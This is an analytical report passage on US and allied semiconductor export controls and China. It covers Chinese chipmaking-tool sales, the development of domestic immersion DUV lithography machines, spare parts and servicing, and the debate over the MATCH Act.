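Sales figures don't show whether the controls helped Chinese toolmakers or held them back. Percentage growth was fastest before the controls, when the companies were tiny. In dollars, their annual sales rose by about $1.4 billion in 2022, $2 billion in both 2023 and 2024, and over $3 billion in 2025. Percentage growth normally slows as companies get larger, so the slowdown doesn't show that the controls held them back. Rising dollar sales don't show that the controls helped either, because the Chinese market doubled between 2022 and 2025.

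Timing doesn't settle the matter either. Chinese toolmakers usually record revenue about a year after they receive an order, so orders that fabs placed because of the October 2022 rule would mostly appear from late 2023. The jump in market share from 8 to 13 per cent in 2022 therefore came too early for that rule to have caused it, though fear of future controls may have done so. The following two years were slower, but fabs were also stockpiling foreign machines. If foreign sales had stayed at their 2022 level of about $22 billion, the Chinese companies' 2024 sales would have given them a share of:

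**7.2 / (22 + 7.2) ≈ 25 per cent**

Their actual share was 16 per cent. This assumes that fabs would not have replaced the missing foreign machines with more Chinese ones, so the true figure could have been higher.

Comparing types of machine seems to support Allen's argument. Chinese firms have made the least progress in lithography, which faces the strictest controls, and much more in etching, where many foreign machines remain on sale. He concludes that technical difficulty predicts progress better than export controls do. But a fab that fears losing all its foreign suppliers has a reason to develop every kind of Chinese machine, including those it can still import. The controls could therefore have increased demand for all of these machines, with the easier ones improving first.

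Comparing customers gives better support to the view that controls drive fabs towards domestic suppliers. Before 2025, according to Lin and colleagues, the rise in Chinese equipment came mainly from advanced logic and NAND, where fabs had the most urgent need. American controls hit those segments hardest. Makers of older logic chips and DRAM changed more slowly. Fuller found that American officials treated YMTC more harshly than the DRAM maker CXMT, and that YMTC was also quicker to adopt Chinese machines. YMTC had started adopting them in 2019, and NAND suits Chinese equipment better, so the comparison isn't clean, but it still roughly fits this view.

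Other causes are hard to separate from the controls because they came at the same time. Chinese officials now reportedly require fabs to buy more than half of the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers, and TrendForce reported in June 2026 that this share should rise to about 70 per cent for older processes by 2027. Some subsidies depend on similar thresholds. The chipmaker Nexchip has said it gets support if Chinese machines make up more than half of its equipment at 120 nanometres and above, or a quarter at 40 and 28 nanometres. The boom in memory chips has given fabs more money to spend, and a worldwide shortage of equipment has delayed deliveries of foreign machines. The government might have introduced some of these policies even without the controls, though probably not all of them as soon.

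The controls probably sped up the adoption of Chinese machines and made the most difficult ones harder to develop. Until about 2022, the toolmakers mainly lacked customers who would take them seriously, and the controls brought them those customers. Their orders now extend into 2027 and components are running late, so more demand helps them less than it did and losing foreign parts hurts them more. Controls on parts are therefore more likely to delay Chinese toolmakers, because they limit what the toolmakers can deliver, than controls on complete machines, which encourage Chinese fabs to buy at home.

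Allen may still be right that relaxing the controls would not bring Chinese customers back for good. He compares it to selling China nuclear submarines, which it would buy, take apart and copy. There is little disagreement that China wants to make its own tools in the long run. But the comparison is less useful for judging how quickly it will do so, since a fab that could freely buy the best American machines would have less reason to help a Chinese company fix its prototypes.

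### The cost to foreign toolmakers

Foreign toolmakers have so far missed out on growth in China more than they have lost existing sales. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA earned nearly $19 billion there in their 2025 financial years. China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $22 billion in 2022 to a record $39.2 billion in 2025. Bernstein expects foreign suppliers' sales in China to stay at about $43 to 44 billion a year from 2026 to 2028, while Chinese toolmakers' sales rise to $33 billion.

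Direct imports from the United States fell by more than 34 per cent in 2025, to about $2 billion, the lowest since 2017, according to a Nikkei Asia analysis published by KrASIA. Imports from Singapore and Malaysia, where the American firms have large factories, reached $9.1 billion. These firms kept the revenue, but some of the work that might have gone to factories in the United States went elsewhere.

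*The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich), another CSIS study, argues that Chinese chipmakers are "designing out" American machines in favour of Chinese, Japanese and European ones, and warns that this will take money away from American research. The American toolmakers Applied Materials and Onto Innovation paid for the study, which is a reason to look for other evidence.

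Lin and colleagues conclude that Chinese fabs cared more about replacing American suppliers than about replacing all foreign ones. Some of the evidence comes from sales in China between 2018 and 2024, which grew by 25 per cent a year for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company, compared with 12 per cent for Applied Materials and 15 per cent for Lam Research, both American. All three compete in etching and deposition, so a general boom in Chinese demand can't easily explain the difference. In 2025, however, Lam's sales in China rose by 36 per cent and Tokyo Electron's fell by 20 per cent, which Lin and colleagues attribute to a change in which Chinese customers were buying.

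ASML and KLA also sold less in China in 2025, although they face little Chinese competition. Stockpiling explains their decline better than a switch to Chinese tools does, so a drop in Western sales does not always mean that Chinese toolmakers took the business.

Lost sales in China have probably had a modest effect on research so far. Applied Materials' finance chief said American restrictions had closed off the equivalent of about 10 per cent of the Chinese market in the 2024 financial year and more than twice as much in 2025. The company's revenue from China in 2025 was $8.53 billion. If it made those sales in 80 per cent of the market and would have sold equally well in the rest, it lost about $2.1 billion, equal to 7.5 per cent of its total revenue. If it had spent the same share of the lost revenue on research as it did of its actual revenue, its research budget would have been 7.5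 per cent larger.

Even that may be too high, because some of the demand moved to other countries. ASML's Roger Dassen said in July 2024 that the company plans according to how many wafers the world needs, wherever they are made. A chip that a Chinese fab can't make may come from a fab in Taiwan or South Korea, which also has to buy machines. Those purchases can make up for lost sales to China in advanced chips, since Chinese fabs can't meet all the demand for them. But when a Chinese fab replaces an American etching machine with one from AMEC, no sale elsewhere makes up for the loss, and such losses should grow as Chinese machines improve.

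## The first Chinese immersion lithography machines

Chinese toolmakers have made the least progress in lithography, but SMIC has been testing a Chinese immersion DUV machine since September 2025. In July 2026 a state-owned company reportedly began producing such machines in small numbers. By early December 2026 no fab had announced that it was using one for volume production.

### SMEE's long effort

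Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has been trying to build advanced lithography machines for more than two decades. According to EqualOcean's *SMEE and China's Attempt to Replace ASML Tools*, Shanghai Electric Group founded the company in 2002, the year the government first included lithography in its 863 Program for high technology. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that SMEE was supposed to develop a dry machine using 193-nanometre light but fell well short. The government started a second programme in 2008.

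In the early 2010s SMEE earned about $50 million from a simpler DUV machine that uses 248-nanometre light, then dropped it for lack of interest. It built a prototype of its dry 193-nanometre machine, the SSA600, in 2011. The forecast calls the SSA600's sales negligible, but James reported that it was in mass production by May 2025. SMEE has had steadier sales of machines that use longer wavelengths than DUV, mostly for packaging finished chips. In 2025 it moved that business into a separate company, AMIES.

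SMEE's immersion machine, the SSA800, is meant for 28-nanometre chips. In December 2023 a shareholder announced online that SMEE had succeeded in building a 28-nanometre machine, then deleted the post. Two years later the science ministry gave SMEE a contract for another machine, the SSC800/10, and the "800" in its name led to rumours of a breakthrough. But the SSC800/10 uses 248-nanometre light and has a resolution of 110 nanometres. Its overlay is 15 nanometres, ten times the 1.50-nanometre limit in the Dutch rules. Machines for coarse layers don't need fine overlay, but the contract gives some idea of what SMEE can reliably deliver.

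In November 2026 SMEE claimed that Chinese suppliers provide more than 90 per cent of the key components in its lithography machines, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). SMEE made a similar statement on social media at about the same time about its dry machines, which it said had processed more than 10 million wafers in chip factories, with an operating rate above 92 per cent. One ASML immersion machine that exposes 250 wafers an hour and works 70 per cent of the time would need about six and a half years to process that many. SMEE therefore still has little experience, but if the claim is true, some of its dry machines now work reliably in production.

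### The machine at SMIC

The immersion machine that SMIC is testing comes from a much younger company, Yuliangsheng, which started in Shanghai in 2022. One of its shareholders is SiCarrier, a Shenzhen toolmaker with reported ties to Huawei, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Said to Test Chinese-Made DUV Lithography Tool from SiCarrier Affiliate* (2025). The Financial Times first reported the test in September 2025. According to van Gerven's summary of that report, *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool* (2025), most of the machine's components are Chinese, but some are foreign. Yuliangsheng may have delivered three machines to fabs for testing by the end of 2025, but nobody has confirmed this.

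All About Industries' *China plans delivery of five own DUV lithography machines this year* describes the machine as designed for 28-nanometre structures in a single exposure. This must refer to the 28-nanometre node rather than the width of the printed lines, because a single immersion exposure cannot print a half-pitch below about 36 nanometres. The lines at that node are further apart than its name suggests. With multiple patterning, the same machine could in principle help make 7-nanometre chips.

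The Financial Times compared the machine with ASML's NXT:1950i, which came out in 2008. That model is older than the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which Chinese fabs already own and can still buy if the Dutch government grants a licence. A Chinese machine that only matched the 1950i would not let SMIC make anything it can't already make, but it would be useful insurance in case foreign governments stopped the remaining sales or the servicing of machines already in China.

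### Aishengna's production plan

On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported, citing two people familiar with the situation, that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion machines. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. The first buyers were to be SMIC, the foundry group Hua Hong and the DRAM maker CXMT.

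Reuters then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, in an article that The Straits Times published as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The name came from a single anonymous source, who said that Aishengna had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Public records support part of this account, showing that Aishengna dates from August 2023, has registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) and shares an address with Yuliangsheng. Its two state-owned shareholders include Shanghai Electric Holding. Aishengna has no website and has published nothing about its work.

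ASML's American-listed shares fell by more than 8 per cent at one point that day and closed 5.8 per cent down, according to *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026). The drop cut the company's value by roughly $44 billion. In China, the shares of several companies linked to lithography rose by the daily limit.

The planned output is small compared with ASML's. The Tom's Hardware article *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026) reports that ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026 and intends to raise its capacity by 30 per cent in 2027. Nikon is the only other established maker.

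| Maker | Period | Immersion machines |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | 2026, expected | About 130 |
| ASML | 2027, planned capacity | About 170 |
| Nikon | Financial year 2024 | 11 |
| Nikon | First three quarters of financial year 2025 | 0 |
| Aishengna | 2026, planned | About 5 |
| Aishengna | 2027, planned | About 20 |

Aishengna's planned output is just under 4 per cent of ASML's in 2026 and about 12 per cent in 2027. If the plan succeeds, China will make more immersion machines than Nikon has recently sold. Nikon has found hardly any buyers despite its long experience with these machines. Aishengna has an advantage in finding buyers because its customers can't count on getting a better machine.

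Reports disagree about how many machines China is building. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Yuliangsheng was set to produce 12 by the end of the year. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) notes that this exceeds the earlier plan, but that the two reports name different companies. One total may include prototypes that the other leaves out. Twelve machines would be only about 9 per cent of the number ASML expects to ship.

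The reports also differ on whether any machines have been delivered. Reuters wrote on 29 July that deliveries were still to come in 2026, but DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) stated the next day that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines. The Financial Times found that SMIC had bought Yuliangsheng's machines and was testing them, which supports the claim that fabs have some. It is unclear whether these are the same five.

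### What a fab needs from a machine

A delivered machine may still be far from making chips for sale. The day after the news, JP Morgan's analysts wrote that producing a handful of immersion machines was different from producing ones suitable for high-volume manufacturing. High-volume manufacturing, they wrote, depends on yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told the South China Morning Post that it is very difficult to build a commercially viable machine that runs day and night for a year.

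Overlay limits which chips the machine can help make. A 3-nanometre error changes the roughly 45-nanometre gap in a 28-nanometre chip by about 7 per cent, and a 20-nanometre gap in a 7-nanometre chip by 15 per cent. A Chinese machine would also have to work alongside ASML's, so its patterns would need to line up with layers printed through a different lens. Because every lens distorts the image slightly differently, a machine can align well with its own earlier layers but poorly with those printed by another machine.

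Throughput, the number of wafers a machine exposes in an hour, and uptime, the share of the time it is available for work, determine how much a fab gets from each machine. The formula used earlier for ten ASML machines can show the effect. Suppose that Aishengna delivers all 20 machines in 2027, and that each exposes 100 wafers an hour and works half the time. These two figures are invented, because nobody has published the real ones. With 40 exposures per wafer, the machines could handle:

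**20 × 100 × 0.50 × 720 / 40 = 18,000 wafers a month**

Twenty ASML machines running at 250 wafers an hour and 70 per cent could handle 63,000. On these assumptions, the 20 Chinese machines would do the work of fewer than six of ASML's.

A fab needs thousands of wafers to judge a machine because a short test can easily miss a serious fault. A machine that spoils 3 per cent of its exposures at random has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 100 test exposures without a mistake. In production, a wafer that needs 40 exposures would have only about a 30 per cent chance of coming through undamaged. For 96 per cent of wafers to survive, the fault rate has to be 0.1 per cent, and ruling out a higher rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 faultless exposures. A fab can strip the resist and repeat a bad exposure if it catches the mistake before etching, but that takes more machine time.

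### Test results up to December 2026

The Financial Times published the most recent detailed account of the tests in September 2026. It reported that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's machine and that Huawei was testing it on its own production lines. They were using it on less complex chips while engineers continued to refine it, and SMIC still relied on ASML's machines for production. Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative* summarises the same report differently, saying that SMIC is using the machine with multiple patterning to make chips at the 7-nanometre level. That is more likely the aim, because a fab would normally start a new machine on easier layers, where mistakes do less damage.

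SMEE said at a trade fair in 2026 that its 28-nanometre immersion machine was in the final stage of customer validation, according to a post on the Chinese financial site East Money cited by TrendForce. SMEE has not named the customer or published any results.

By early December 2026, no Chinese maker or fab had published overlay, throughput, uptime or yield figures for an immersion machine, or announced that one had passed its tests. This doesn't prove that the machines have failed, because a fab might keep a success secret to avoid new controls. In October 2026, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that Chinese lithography makers had made no significant progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). ASML knows these fabs well, but Fouquet also had investors to reassure and a proposed American sales ban to argue against.

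### How long it might take

Published forecasts for Chinese immersion lithography differ by several years. According to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), the bank UBS expects China to reach high-volume production of immersion machines between 2028 and 2031, and puts the country roughly where ASML was in 2004, when it shipped its first immersion machine. The AI Futures Project expects large-scale commercial use of Chinese machines capable of 7-nanometre production between 2032 and 2038, with 2035 as the middle estimate.

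The second forecast comes from ASML's history, which the AI Futures Project applies in two ways:

- The industry took 30 years to get from its first DUV research machine in 1988 to commercial 7-nanometre production in 2018. Adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. Counting instead from each company's first 248-nanometre machine, 1991 for ASML and 2011 for SMEE, gives 2038.
- Yuliangsheng's prototype of 2025 resembles ASML's machines of 2007. ASML needed eight more years to produce the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7-nanometre chips, and TSMC began commercial production at that node three years later. That gives 2033 to 2036.

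The two forecasts are compatible, because a machine good enough for 28-nanometre chips should arrive years before one good enough for 7-nanometre chips. ASML took four or five years to get from its first immersion machine to the 1950i. At that pace, China would have a production machine comparable to the 1950i in 2030 or 2031, near the end of UBS's range.

The second method seems better because it starts from an actual machine. The first counts from SMEE's founding, although SMEE made little progress for much of the time since. Both methods depend on a single company's history. China could be faster, because its engineers can take apart the ASML immersion machines it already has, which they can't do with a complete EUV machine. It could also be slower, because its fabs have less experience and have avoided domestic lithography machines. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial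 Times that no chipmaker had ever dared to switch one on in its fab.

### Huawei and the German lenses

Huawei is now trying to overcome that reluctance. The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that the company invests in the makers of lithography parts and helps get the finished machines into fabs. Bernstein's Lin Qingyuan told the newspaper that Huawei plays "a project management role", according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lin thinks a prototype achieves nothing by itself, because somebody has to coordinate thousands of suppliers and customers.

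Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier, the company from which Yuliangsheng emerged. The AI Futures Project describes SiCarrier as a spin-off from Huawei, and Reuters calls it Huawei-backed. The denial and the reports don't necessarily conflict, because Huawei could direct much of SiCarrier's work without owning shares in it. An essay in American Affairs describes other Chinese chip companies as wary of Huawei's growing dominance, and SMIC as under pressure to push its ASML machines beyond their intended use to make Huawei's chips.

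According to the same Financial Times report, Yuliangsheng's machines use Zeiss lenses to project the pattern onto the wafer. Zeiss told the newspaper that it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Industry sources suggested that the lenses could have come from China's second-hand market, in which case both accounts could be true.

If the lenses are second-hand, their supply limits how many machines China can build. Taking a lens from a working ASML machine in China doesn't increase the total, and the new machine is probably worse than the one it replaces. Only lenses from scrapped machines, or from used ones bought abroad, increase the total. There can't be many of these, since ASML's machines usually stay in use for decades. To build twenty machines a year, China would probably need lenses made in China.

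Huawei's investment arm, Habo, and another Huawei-backed fund have invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, a possible supplier that the optical materials company Castech spun off in 2022. Castech has named ASML and Huawei as customers, so it has experience with some lithography materials, but making crystals for lasers is very different from making a complete projection lens.

### Japanese parts and materials

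James reports that many of the machine's critical components still come from Japan, and that supplier delays have limited output in 2026 to about five machines. It is not publicly known which Japanese parts Aishengna's machines contain. The laser may be one, since Japan's Gigaphoton and two other foreign firms, Cymer and Coherent, together have more than 80 per cent of the market for 193-nanometre lasers.

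The main Chinese alternative is Beijing RSLaser, in which Habo has also invested. SMEE's immersion machine reportedly uses a high-energy RSLaser source. But Tom's Hardware describes RSLaser's 193-nanometre laser as a prototype for 90- and 65-nanometre work, generations behind what a 28-nanometre immersion machine needs. Either RSLaser has improved quickly or SMEE's machine is further from production than SMEE suggests.

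Fabs also depend on Japan for tracks, the machines that coat wafers with resist and develop it. They buy each lithography machine together with a track because the two have to match closely. Japan's Tokyo Electron had 89 per cent of the world track market in 2022. Tracks from China's Kingsemi have reached the 28-nanometre class, and the company is working on 14.

The resist itself is a bigger gap. Four Japanese companies sell 72.5 per cent of the resist for 193-nanometre light, while Chinese suppliers have less than 1 per cent of the market for immersion resist. One Chinese supplier, Nata Opto-electronic, passed its first customer test in December 2020 but had sold little by 2024. The chairman of another, Xuzhou B&C, thinks mass production of China's core advanced resists is five years away.

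### What controls on components could do

Governments could try to delay the Chinese machines by restricting these parts, but the lenses and the Japanese components would need different measures. Zeiss already refuses to sell to Chinese toolmakers, so banning those sales would change nothing. The toolmakers more likely get the lenses from used machines or through dealers. To stop this, governments would have to control the resale of old ASML machines, including models too old to be covered by the current Dutch limits, and track what happens to them. They could do little about lenses already in China.

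New Japanese parts are easier to stop, because a known manufacturer has to make and ship each one. But Japan's rules, unlike the American ones, cover only listed products, so a part that isn't on the list can generally be shipped to Aishengna. Extending the American Entity List rules to subsidiaries of listed companies might not help, because state companies own Aishengna, and no toolmaker on the Entity List, such as SiCarrier, appears among its shareholders.

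Timing would matter even more for parts than for complete machines. Aishengna needs only about 20 sets of components, plus some spares, for its 2027 plan. It could stockpile these far more easily than Chinese fabs could stockpile ASML machines in 2023. If Japan announced a draft restriction and applied it four months later, as it did with its 2023 rules, the restriction could come too late to affect the first 20 machines. It would affect production in the following years more, if Chinese suppliers still couldn't replace the parts by then.

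Resist is much harder to stockpile, because fabs use it up with every wafer and it has a limited shelf life. But every ASML immersion machine in China needs it too, so cutting off the supply would hurt fabs that make ordinary chips for cars and appliances as well as SMIC's advanced lines. Japan would lose those sales and probably face Chinese retaliation, in order to delay a machine that no fab is yet known to use in production.

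## Servicing, spare parts and the MATCH Act

Chinese fabs already own the immersion machines that print SMIC's 7-nanometre chips, and export controls cannot undo those sales. But the fabs still need ASML's engineers, parts and software to keep the machines accurate, which gives foreign governments some leverage for years after the sale. The Dutch government has mostly not restricted this support. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would stop much of it, and by early December 2026 the bill's supporters were close to attaching it to the annual defence bill.

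### What a machine needs after delivery

An immersion machine has to place each pattern within a nanometre or two of the one beneath it while the wafer moves at high speed. Heat, wear and tiny changes in the optics gradually push the patterns out of place. Engineers measure and correct these errors, replace worn parts, trace faults and help the fab adjust its process. The U.S. House version of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) counts all of this as servicing, along with installation, software updates and training, whether engineers do the work in the fab or remotely.

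Some parts wear out on a fairly regular schedule. The laser in an immersion machine makes its light by sending electrical discharges through a gas, and the discharges slowly erode the electrodes. A typical laser of this kind fires 6,000 times a second, and the chamber that holds the gas might last for 60 billion pulses. If the laser fires for half of each day, or 43,200 seconds, the chamber lasts about:

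**60,000,000,000 / (6,000 × 43,200) ≈ 230 days**

A fab with no spare chambers would start losing machines within eight months. But chambers can be stored, and a fab with two spares for each machine could keep running for nearly two years.

A fab can also strip one machine for parts to keep others running. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 machines suffer 50 random failures a year and that each stripped machine provides ten usable parts. The fab then strips five machines a year and loses half of the 100 in ten years. Stripping works much less well for parts that wear out, because the stripped machine's parts are about as worn as those in the other machines.

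Public estimates of how quickly a machine declines without its maker's support are little better than guesses. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) predicts that yields would start falling within 12 to 18 months, but gives no source. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that losing service could make Huawei's machines obsolete within a few years. The two estimates are compatible, since yields would fall before a machine became useless.

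A loss of servicing would probably reduce SMIC's output of its most advanced chips, including AI processors, long before it closed a fab. A machine whose overlay has slipped from 1.5 to 4 nanometres is too inaccurate for the tightest layers of a 7-nanometre chip but can still print coarser ones, so SMIC could move its worn machines to those layers or to older chips. Breakdowns would reduce output further. In the earlier example of ten immersion machines, a fall in their time in use from 70 to 50 per cent cut the fab's monthly output from 31,500 wafers to 22,500.

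### How many machines are at stake

IO+ reports, again without a source, that more than 300 ASML systems operate in China. ASML's sales provide a rough check. Going by China's share of its system sales, Chinese buyers spent about €6.4 billion on its machines in 2023, €8.9 billion in 2024, €8.1 billion in 2025 and €4 billion in the first nine months of 2026. That is about €27.4 billion in all. If half of it went on immersion machines at roughly €70 million each, they bought:

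**0.5 × 27,400 / 70 ≈ 196 immersion machines**

If three-quarters of the money went on immersion machines, the number rises to about 290. But ASML expects to ship only about 130 of them worldwide in 2026. At that rate, 290 would be 60 per cent of all the immersion machines it built in the period, so the lower figure is more believable. Chinese fabs also bought immersion machines before 2023, and those could bring the total to around 300.

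IO+'s figure is therefore plausible for immersion machines alone. It is much too low for all ASML systems, because the rest of the money would have bought hundreds of cheaper dry and inspection machines.

### When the American engineers left

The closest thing to a test of a servicing ban began in October 2022, when the US persons rule barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese fabs without a licence. Within days, according to press reports at the time, KLA and Lam Research suspended support for machines at the memory maker YMTC and began withdrawing staff. ASML told its American employees not to serve any Chinese customers while it worked out which fabs the rule covered. A week later it told investors that the direct effect would be limited because, as a European company, it could keep shipping DUV machines from Europe. It also had many non-American engineers.

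The controls set back YMTC's expansion for a time, but by the second quarter of 2026 the company ranked third in the world in NAND shipments. A chipmaker can evidently survive losing one country's engineers if it has spare parts, other foreign suppliers and domestic toolmakers willing to help.

YMTC's experience is weaker evidence about lithography. Its American machines mostly did etching, deposition and inspection. Chinese companies could replace many of those, but none of its ASML lithography machines, and the American rule did not stop ASML's Dutch or Chinese engineers from working on them. A ban that also covered those engineers would be much harder to withstand than the rule YMTC survived.

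American officials then tried to persuade the Netherlands to close this gap. In April 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that a delegation including Alan Estevez, then the Commerce Department's top export control official, was about to visit the country to press for an end to ASML's repairs of machines in China. The Biden administration did not get a general ban. In June 2025 Estevez's successor, Jeffrey Kessler, told a congressional hearing that other countries were undermining American controls by "backfilling", or taking the orders that American firms had to refuse. *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that he threatened to act alone if the Netherlands and Japan did not cooperate.

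### What the MATCH Act would change

Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in the House on 2 April 2026, and a companion bill followed in the Senate. The bill would give allies 150 days to adopt controls like the American ones. If they did not, the US government would have to apply its own rules to their companies.

| | Rules in early December 2026 | House bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
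| New immersion machines | Dutch licence needed for overlay of 2.40 nm or less, judged case by case | Licence needed for every model, with a policy of denial |
| Ordinary Dutch and Japanese tools for SMIC's older fabs | Mostly allowed | Licence needed, with a policy of denial |
| Servicing by Dutch and Japanese firms | Licences for some parts and software, but not for repair work as such | Licence needed, with a policy of denial |
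| Existing foreign-owned fabs in China | American licences, judged case by case | Generally exempt |

The bill would control certain kinds of machine anywhere in China. The minimum list includes immersion DUV machines, tools that make the vertical connections through stacked chips, which HBM needs, and tools that etch at very low temperatures, which help make the deep holes in NAND. Officials would have to add any other machine that China cannot yet produce in high volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Because these countrywide controls apply to servicing as well as sales, a Chinese fab that makes 28-nanometre chips for cars could lose ASML's support for its immersion machines.

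For certain factories, the bill covers almost everything they buy. These include fabs that make advanced chips and any factory that belongs, or has ever belonged, to SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker. An advanced SMIC fab could therefore no longer get machines by ordering them in the name of an older one. The same restrictions apply to companies that have a joint development agreement or "similar type of arrangement" with any of the listed firms. Many Chinese fabs now help domestic toolmakers develop machines, so a strict official could apply the restrictions to most of the country's chip industry.

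To enforce this abroad, the bill would extend American jurisdiction to any foreign machine that contains any American content or a chip made using American technology. It would also let officials restrict the American components that go into foreign machines, which is more practical. ASML's subsidiary Cymer, for example, makes lasers in San Diego for ASML's immersion machines. The US government could forbid their use in machines bound for China, and ASML would find that hard to ignore regardless of the Dutch government's view of the law.

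Officials may extend the 150 days once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps to comply. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the deadline would fall around the end of May 2027, or in late August with the full extension. Before granting the extension, officials would have to report what they were doing to prevent stockpiling. They would have no such duty for the first 150 days, when Chinese fabs would surely order laser chambers and other spares. Fabs would find it harder to stockpile engineers' experience, although many of ASML's field engineers in China are presumably Chinese and could go to work for its customers.

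Supporters see the change from regulation to law as the main gain. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, points out that no future president could undo the controls alone. Under the House bill, that protection would end when the law expires, five years after enactment. If Chinese immersion machines capable of 7-nanometre work arrive in the early to mid-2030s, as the AI Futures Project forecasts, the law would expire around the same time or somewhat earlier.

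### Into the defence bill

Few bills on export controls pass on their own, so supporters tried to attach the MATCH Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

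The last obstacle among the congressional leaders was Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, which is responsible for export controls. He first signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills and would soon release the combined text.

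The MATCH Act was therefore likely to pass in some form, but it was not yet law in early December 2026. Both houses still had to vote on the combined bill, and President Trump had to sign it. If the leaders dropped the act from that bill, its supporters would have to reintroduce it, because unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress takes over on 3 January 2027.

The MATCH Act's chances of passing had improved for reasons unrelated to lithography. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that support grew after press reports of suspected Chinese spying connected with Nvidia, the AI chip designer. This support may help the act pass, but it is weak evidence of how firmly Congress would back the controls if China retaliated.

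### A ban or a licence

Faisal also reports that negotiators softened the servicing rules, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban. The change may be smaller than it sounds, because the House bill also required a licence rather than banning service outright, though it directed officials to refuse the licence. The sponsors' summary from the Senate Democrats describes this as prohibiting service, which is reasonable if every applicant can expect a refusal.

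If the final text keeps the policy of denial, the reported concession would change little besides the wording. Without that policy, the Commerce Department could let ASML repair machines in fabs that make older chips but not in SMIC's advanced ones. It could also approve nearly everything, as it seems to have done for American toolmakers in 2023.

A licence also gives a government more leverage than a ban. Once ASML's engineers have left for good, Washington has nothing more to withhold, and Chinese fabs have every reason to learn to manage without them. If the fabs need a new American approval every year, they stay dependent and have something to lose. But a president can trade away a licence in a deal with Beijing, which the bill's supporters want to prevent.

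### The case for forcing the allies

The sponsors argue that controls only work if every supplier applies them. FDD Action says looser Dutch and Japanese rules let Chinese chipmakers import hundreds of older DUV machines and use them to make advanced chips with multiple patterning. The evidence supports most of this. The Netherlands did not control the NXT:1980i until September 2024, nearly two years after the first American rule, and ASML still sells it to some Chinese customers.

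American toolmakers would benefit too, because they would no longer lose orders to foreign rivals. This helps explain the bill's broad support, but it doesn't make the security argument wrong.

The sponsors' assumption that pressure will produce cooperation is less well supported. The controls have so far relied on allied governments, which know their own companies, issue the licences and check the shipments. The Dutch government enforces the most successful control, the ban on EUV machines, by refusing licences. Under pressure, it would probably keep refusing them for its own security reasons, but it might be less willing to share information or agree to the next restriction.

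### The Dutch campaign

The Dutch government first tried to negotiate. In June, foreign trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma met the American commerce secretary and members of Congress (van Gerven, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*, 2026). In September, Prime Minister Rob Jetten was still confident of a solution (Nieuws.nl, *Jetten rekent op oplossing voor dreigende restricties ASML*, 2026).

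By November the tone had changed, and the foreign ministry called measures that reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners". Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The same day, members from almost every party present backed a motion asking Congress not to pass the act in its current form. The motion acknowledges that the two countries share the same security concerns (Nieuws.nl, 2026, *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen*). The objection is to who decides on export controls and how much the act covers.

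Jetten planned to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. His government wanted to separate the act from the defence bill because it saw no chance that Congress would reject the whole package, according to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ASML bespreken met Trump op G20 in Miami* (2026). The summit might already be too late, since the leaders expected to release the text before then. On 4 December, The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that he would also appeal directly to Congress.

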